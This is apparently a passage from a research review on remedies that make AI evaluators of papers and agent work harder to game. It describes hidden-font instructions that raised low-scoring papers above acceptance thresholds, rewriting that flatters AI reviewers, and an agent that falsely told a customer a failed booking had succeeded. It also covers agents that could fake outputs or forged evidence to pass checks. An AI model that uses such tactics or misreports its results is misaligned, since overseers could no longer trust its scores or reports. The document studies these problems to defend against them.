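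The audit tests only the average, so scores can pass it and no longer be valid. If the evaluator overrates a tenth of the papers by 1.8 points and underrates the rest by 0.2, the errors cancel out and the scores pass. But the overrated papers will be overrepresented at the top of the ranking. Landesberg and Narayan suggest testing each tenth of the score range separately. That takes many more labels, so a developer who mainly cares about the best papers could start with the top tenth.

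## Tests of ways to make evaluators harder to game

Recalibration corrects an evaluator's scores after authors have learned to raise them. Other remedies are meant to make the scores harder to raise. A remedy may improve agreement with experts on ordinary papers but still fail once people tailor their papers to the new evaluator, so the most informative tests include attempts to raise that evaluator's scores.

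### Training on scientists' preferences

A general-purpose model may reward confident wording because it has never learned what scientists in a particular field value. To address this, Bao and colleagues trained the open 14-billion-parameter model Qwen3-14B on ratings from their survey of scientists. The resulting reward model gives each hypothesis separate scores for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true.

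The training compares pairs of hypotheses that the same scientist rated, and tries to reduce this loss for each pair:

loss = −log *σ*(*Δ* − *λm*)

Here *Δ* is the model's score for the hypothesis the scientist preferred minus its score for the other one, *m* is the gap between the scientist's two ratings, and *λ* sets the weight given to that gap. The function *σ* converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose *λ* is 1 and the model scores the preferred hypothesis 0.5 higher. The loss is 0.97 if the scientist's ratings were one point apart, but 2.58 if they were three points apart. The model therefore learns to score two hypotheses further apart when the scientist rated them further apart.

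Bao and colleagues tested the model on pairs they had kept out of the training data. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Evaluator | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on biology ratings, tested on biology | 69% | 62% | 67% |
| Trained on social science ratings, tested on social science | 64% | 62% | 67% |
| Best general reward model | 49% | 53% | 55% |
| o4-mini Deep Research, asked which hypothesis is better | 61% | 59% | 61% |

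The training clearly helped, but the trained model outperforms o4-mini by much less than it outperforms the general reward models. Unlike o4-mini, it is also not sensitive to the wording of the question or the order of the hypotheses.

Bao and colleagues note that their models exceed the 61% agreement between conference reviewers, but those reviewers were judging different material. The reward model's prompt also included the scientist's own ideas, which conference reviewers don't have. Scientists rated hypotheses that resembled their own as less novel and more likely to be true, so some of the model's accuracy may come from measuring resemblance.

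Nobody in the study wrote hypotheses to score well with the reward model. An idea generator trained on the model's scores might learn to raise the probability score by staying close to a scientist's existing work. The TIGER experiment gives reason for concern, because training on an imitation of a rater's preferences backfired there without other checks.

### Learning a rubric from verified outcomes

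Evaluators sometimes pass failed work because the agent describes it as a success. In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this with RubricForge, which learns a rubric from cases with known outcomes. They tested it on customer-service and shopping agents, where a program can check whether the agent changed the booking or bought the right item.

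RubricForge starts with a generic rubric. A language model uses it to judge some transcripts, is told which verdicts were wrong, and rewrites the rubric to describe visible signs of success or failure. The method keeps a new version if it does at least as well as the earlier ones on a separate set of transcripts. After about 200 judgements the rubric is final, and the evaluator applies it to new transcripts without access to the outcomes.

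The customer-service test had 62 transcripts, of which 52 were failures. The evaluator passed nine of the failures when it used the generic rubric and six when it used the learned one. In one of the three cases that changed, the booking tool had reported that the payment did not add up, but the agent told the customer that the booking had succeeded.

Quinn and colleagues describe this as roughly half as many false passes, but a drop from nine to six is only a third. Three changed verdicts are also very little evidence, because all three would go the same way about a quarter of the time if the two rubrics were equally good. In the shopping test, false passes fell only from 23 to 22 out of 47.

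The evaluator also rejected eight of the ten successful customer-service transcripts, whichever rubric it used. An evaluator that rejected everything would have no false passes. With the learned rubric, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was about 0.08, far too low to usefully correct the pass rate. The evaluator was a small, old model, Qwen2.5-7B, and a stronger one might make better use of the same rubric.

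Quinn and colleagues argue that learning from real outcomes helps an evaluator resist Goodhart's law, but they did not test this by training an agent to pass the learned rubric. An agent trained that way might learn to produce the signs of success the rubric lists, such as a customer's confirmation, without completing the task.

### Specific conditions and stored evidence

In *Into the Unknown*, Lee and colleagues replaced the question of whether a paper is good science with conditions that scientists had set. Rewording the paper can't meet many of these conditions, because they require evidence from outside it. The required files could include a plan timestamped before the evaluation runs, a training log for each random seed, and a record of attempted work. Wahi's rule-based checks on an agent's instructions have a similar advantage.

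The verdicts are also easier to check than an overall rating. Alfaqeeh and colleagues explain that the grader marks each condition as passed, failed or undetermined, and gives a written reason that cites the evidence. A person can look up the evidence for a disputed verdict without reading the whole submission.

None of the 135 submissions met all the conditions, even though the agents knew them in advance and could return to their work up to five times, so publishing conditions doesn't necessarily make them easy to satisfy. But this was a weak test of gaming, because the agents did not revise in response to the grader's verdicts and Lee and colleagues did not train them on its scores. GPT-6-Astra already passed 98% of the individual integrity items, and under stronger pressure an agent could learn to forge the remaining evidence.

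The benchmark also does not test whether an agent can find a question worth asking, because the scientists chose the research directions. A submission that missed its target but discovered something more important would still fail the conditions.

### Hidden and rotating criteria

A conference could instead keep some criteria secret, or change them regularly, so that authors can't write for a fixed list. The *Rubric Dropout* experiment tested a version of this under strong selection pressure. Leaving out a random half of the criteria at each training step reduced the fall in the independent score by only about a quarter.

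Rotation probably helped so little because omitted criteria soon returned. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being left out at each step, the chance that it is missing from ten steps in a row is about 1 in 1,000. Rotation also doesn't make the grader better at judging whether an answer meets a criterion.

Criteria that never appear in training might work better, but authors who can submit many versions could infer some of them from the scores. Secrecy also makes things harder for honest authors, who need to know what evidence a conference expects.

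### Comparing papers in pairs

An evaluator that gives most papers the same score can't choose among them. In Landesberg's chatbot study, asking the model to compare two answers directly removed most of the ties. *SCAN* (2025), which describes a method for evaluating language models, notes that comparing items in pairs usually gives more reliable results, but that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of items. Comparing every pair takes 4,950 judgements for 100 papers and 499,500 for 1,000.

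Paired comparison can also be easier to game. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (*Pairwise or Pointwise?*, 2025) recorded which of two chatbot answers an evaluator preferred, then had a language model rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, more long-winded or more flattering. The rewritten answer won in about 35% of cases when the evaluator compared the two directly, but in only 9% when it scored each separately.

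A second test helps explain the difference. Tripathi and colleagues asked models to judge only whether answers followed formatting instructions, and used pairs in which both answers followed all of them. When the models scored each answer separately, the scores tied for 85% to 93% of pairs, depending on the model. When they compared the two answers directly, they declared a tie only 2% to 7% of the time, although the prompt offered that option. When they picked a winner, they often chose on style. The prompts told them not to let length influence their judgement, so an instruction to ignore style is not a reliable defence.

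The evaluators were open models from 2024, and the answers were much shorter than papers. The rewriting model, o3-mini, may have improved some of the losing answers, in which case some of the reversals were deserved. This matters less when comparing the two methods, because both were tested on the same kinds of rewrite.

### Panels of different models

Combining scores from several companies' models should reduce mistakes that only one of them makes. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) compared 12 models on papers from NeurIPS and ICLR, and found that the Gemini, Qwen and Llama models rated papers too highly, by up to 2.43 points, while GPT-5.4 and its smaller version rated them too low.

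The model families also responded differently to hidden instructions. An attack that concealed text with altered fonts raised 65% to 76% of low-scoring papers above the acceptance threshold when the reviewer was a Gemini model or GPT-4o-mini. The GPT-5 family was much more resistant. A conference with a mixed panel could have a person inspect any paper that one family rates unusually highly. The conference would first have to calibrate each model, because differences of a point or two between models are normal.

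Panels offer less protection against visible rewriting, because edits that raise one model's score also tend to raise the scores other models give. Yang and colleagues measured average gains of 1.21 points with the model that guided the edits and 0.88 with others. Optimising a paper for one model in a panel of three would therefore raise the panel's average by roughly (1.21 + 0.88 + 0.88) / 3, or 0.99 points, which is less than a fifth below the gain with the guiding model alone.

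The gains that carried over to other models varied widely, so using the panel's lowest score might work better than using the average. But a good paper could then be rejected because of one model's harsh score. Authors can also run the same public models and optimise for the whole panel.

A panel also can't correct a bias that all its members share. In the *LLM-REVal* experiment, for example, Li and colleagues found that every reviewer model preferred AI-written papers.

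### Standardising the style

A conference could have a language model rewrite every paper in the same plain style before an evaluator scores it. The papers would then be similarly polished, so authors with better writing tools would have less of an advantage.

The results from Yang and colleagues suggest that plain rewriting would leave much of the problem in place. Their agent succeeded more often when it reframed a paper than when it polished one. It kept 45% of the versions from rounds that expanded the discussion, but only 30% from rounds that reformatted tables and 26% from rounds that added algorithm boxes. Overall, it kept 31% of versions. Rewriting a paper plainly would remove some polish, but if the rewrite preserved the paper's meaning, it would also preserve the account of why the work matters.

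The conference could go further and remove the abstract, introduction, related work and discussion, but the evaluator would then have much less information about originality and significance. Yang's pairs of original and edited papers would make a good test of either approach. Researchers could standardise both versions of each paper, score them again, and measure how much of the gain remained.

### Training against an attacker

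An evaluator can also be trained on attempts to fool it. *SafeReview* (2026) trains an AI reviewer and an attacker together, so the attacker keeps adapting as the reviewer improves. This directly tests the reviewer under selection pressure, but only against hidden instructions.

Training the reviewer alongside the attacker improved only slightly on static training. Its false-positive rates against three versions of the attacker were 38.2%, 45.3% and 37.0%, compared with 40.5%, 46.6% and 40.6% for a statically trained reviewer. The underlying model was already the most resistant of those tested, which may have left less room for improvement. The same approach could use an attacker that reframes papers in visible text, as Yang's agent did, but good training examples would be harder to get because some of its edits might deserve a higher score.

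Another weakness of hidden text is that it doesn't appear in an image of the page. Teo and colleagues inserted instructions into 50 rejected papers and gave their system each paper as both text and images, but it reported the manipulation in only eight. Its average score rose by just 0.26 points, which understates the problem because severe penalties for the papers it caught probably offset increases for others (the change in score had a standard deviation of 1.85 points). A program that compares the extracted text with the visible page might catch more of these attacks than an AI reviewer that has to notice them while reading.

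### Running experiments again

Rerunning a paper's code can catch invented results, which no change to the evaluator's prompt can reliably detect. It also exposes results that came from luck, if the new run uses different random seeds. But honest papers can fail too, since many of the failures Shen and colleagues found had practical causes.

Rerunning a submission can take a lot of time and computing power. The agents took an average of 14 hours to produce each submission to *Into the Unknown*, while grading each one took about 28 minutes. A rerun would usually take less than 14 hours, because that figure includes writing and failed attempts. However, six of the 15 topics required a machine with eight high-end graphics processors.

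A conference could save money by rerunning only a few of a paper's results, chosen at random after submission. Suppose a paper reports 20 results and four are invented. Rerunning three of them gives a 51% chance of including at least one invented result, and rerunning five gives a 72% chance. If only one result is invented, the chances fall to 15% and 25%.

An agent could game this check by writing code that prints the expected number without doing the calculation. To catch this, someone would have to read the code, or change the input data and see whether the results change as they should.

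### Random expert audits

Experts can check qualities that no program can test, but their time is the most expensive part of any remedy.

| Work | Reported or implied cost |
|---|---|
| One review by Teo's system, without a literature search | About $0.50 |
| Scientists' ratings for Bao's survey | About 1,700 hours in total, at 15 minutes per scientist |
| Expert comparison of research plans by Goel and colleagues | 225 hours for 100 research goals |
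| Expert assessment of reviews by Kim and colleagues | 469 hours for 82 papers |

The last figure equals 5.7 hours per paper. At that rate, experts would need 5,700 hours to assess 1,000 papers, but 285 hours to assess a random 5% of them.

Random audits can also remove the incentive to game a score during training. Let *s* be the evaluator's score, *e* the expert's rating, and *p* the share of papers that experts audit. The developer uses *s* as the reward for papers without an audit, and the following reward for the others:

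reward = *s* + (*e* − *s*) / *p*

Suppose the evaluator gives a paper 7, an expert would give it 5.5, and experts audit 5% of papers. The reward is 7 if the paper is not audited and −23 if it is. The average reward is 5.5, the same as the expert's rating, so wording that raises only the evaluator's score gains nothing on average.

This works only if the writing system can't predict which papers experts will audit. The occasional large penalties would also make training unstable. Auditing more papers would make them smaller. With an audit rate of 20%, the penalised reward in the example would be −0.5 instead of −23, but experts would have to read four times as many papers.

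Penalties are harder to apply to human authors. A conference can reject a paper with invented results, but rewording a paper to please an AI reviewer breaks no current conference policy. The organisers can still use audits to recalibrate the scores, but rewording can sway experts too, so recalibration removes only the part of a score increase that experts would not also have given.
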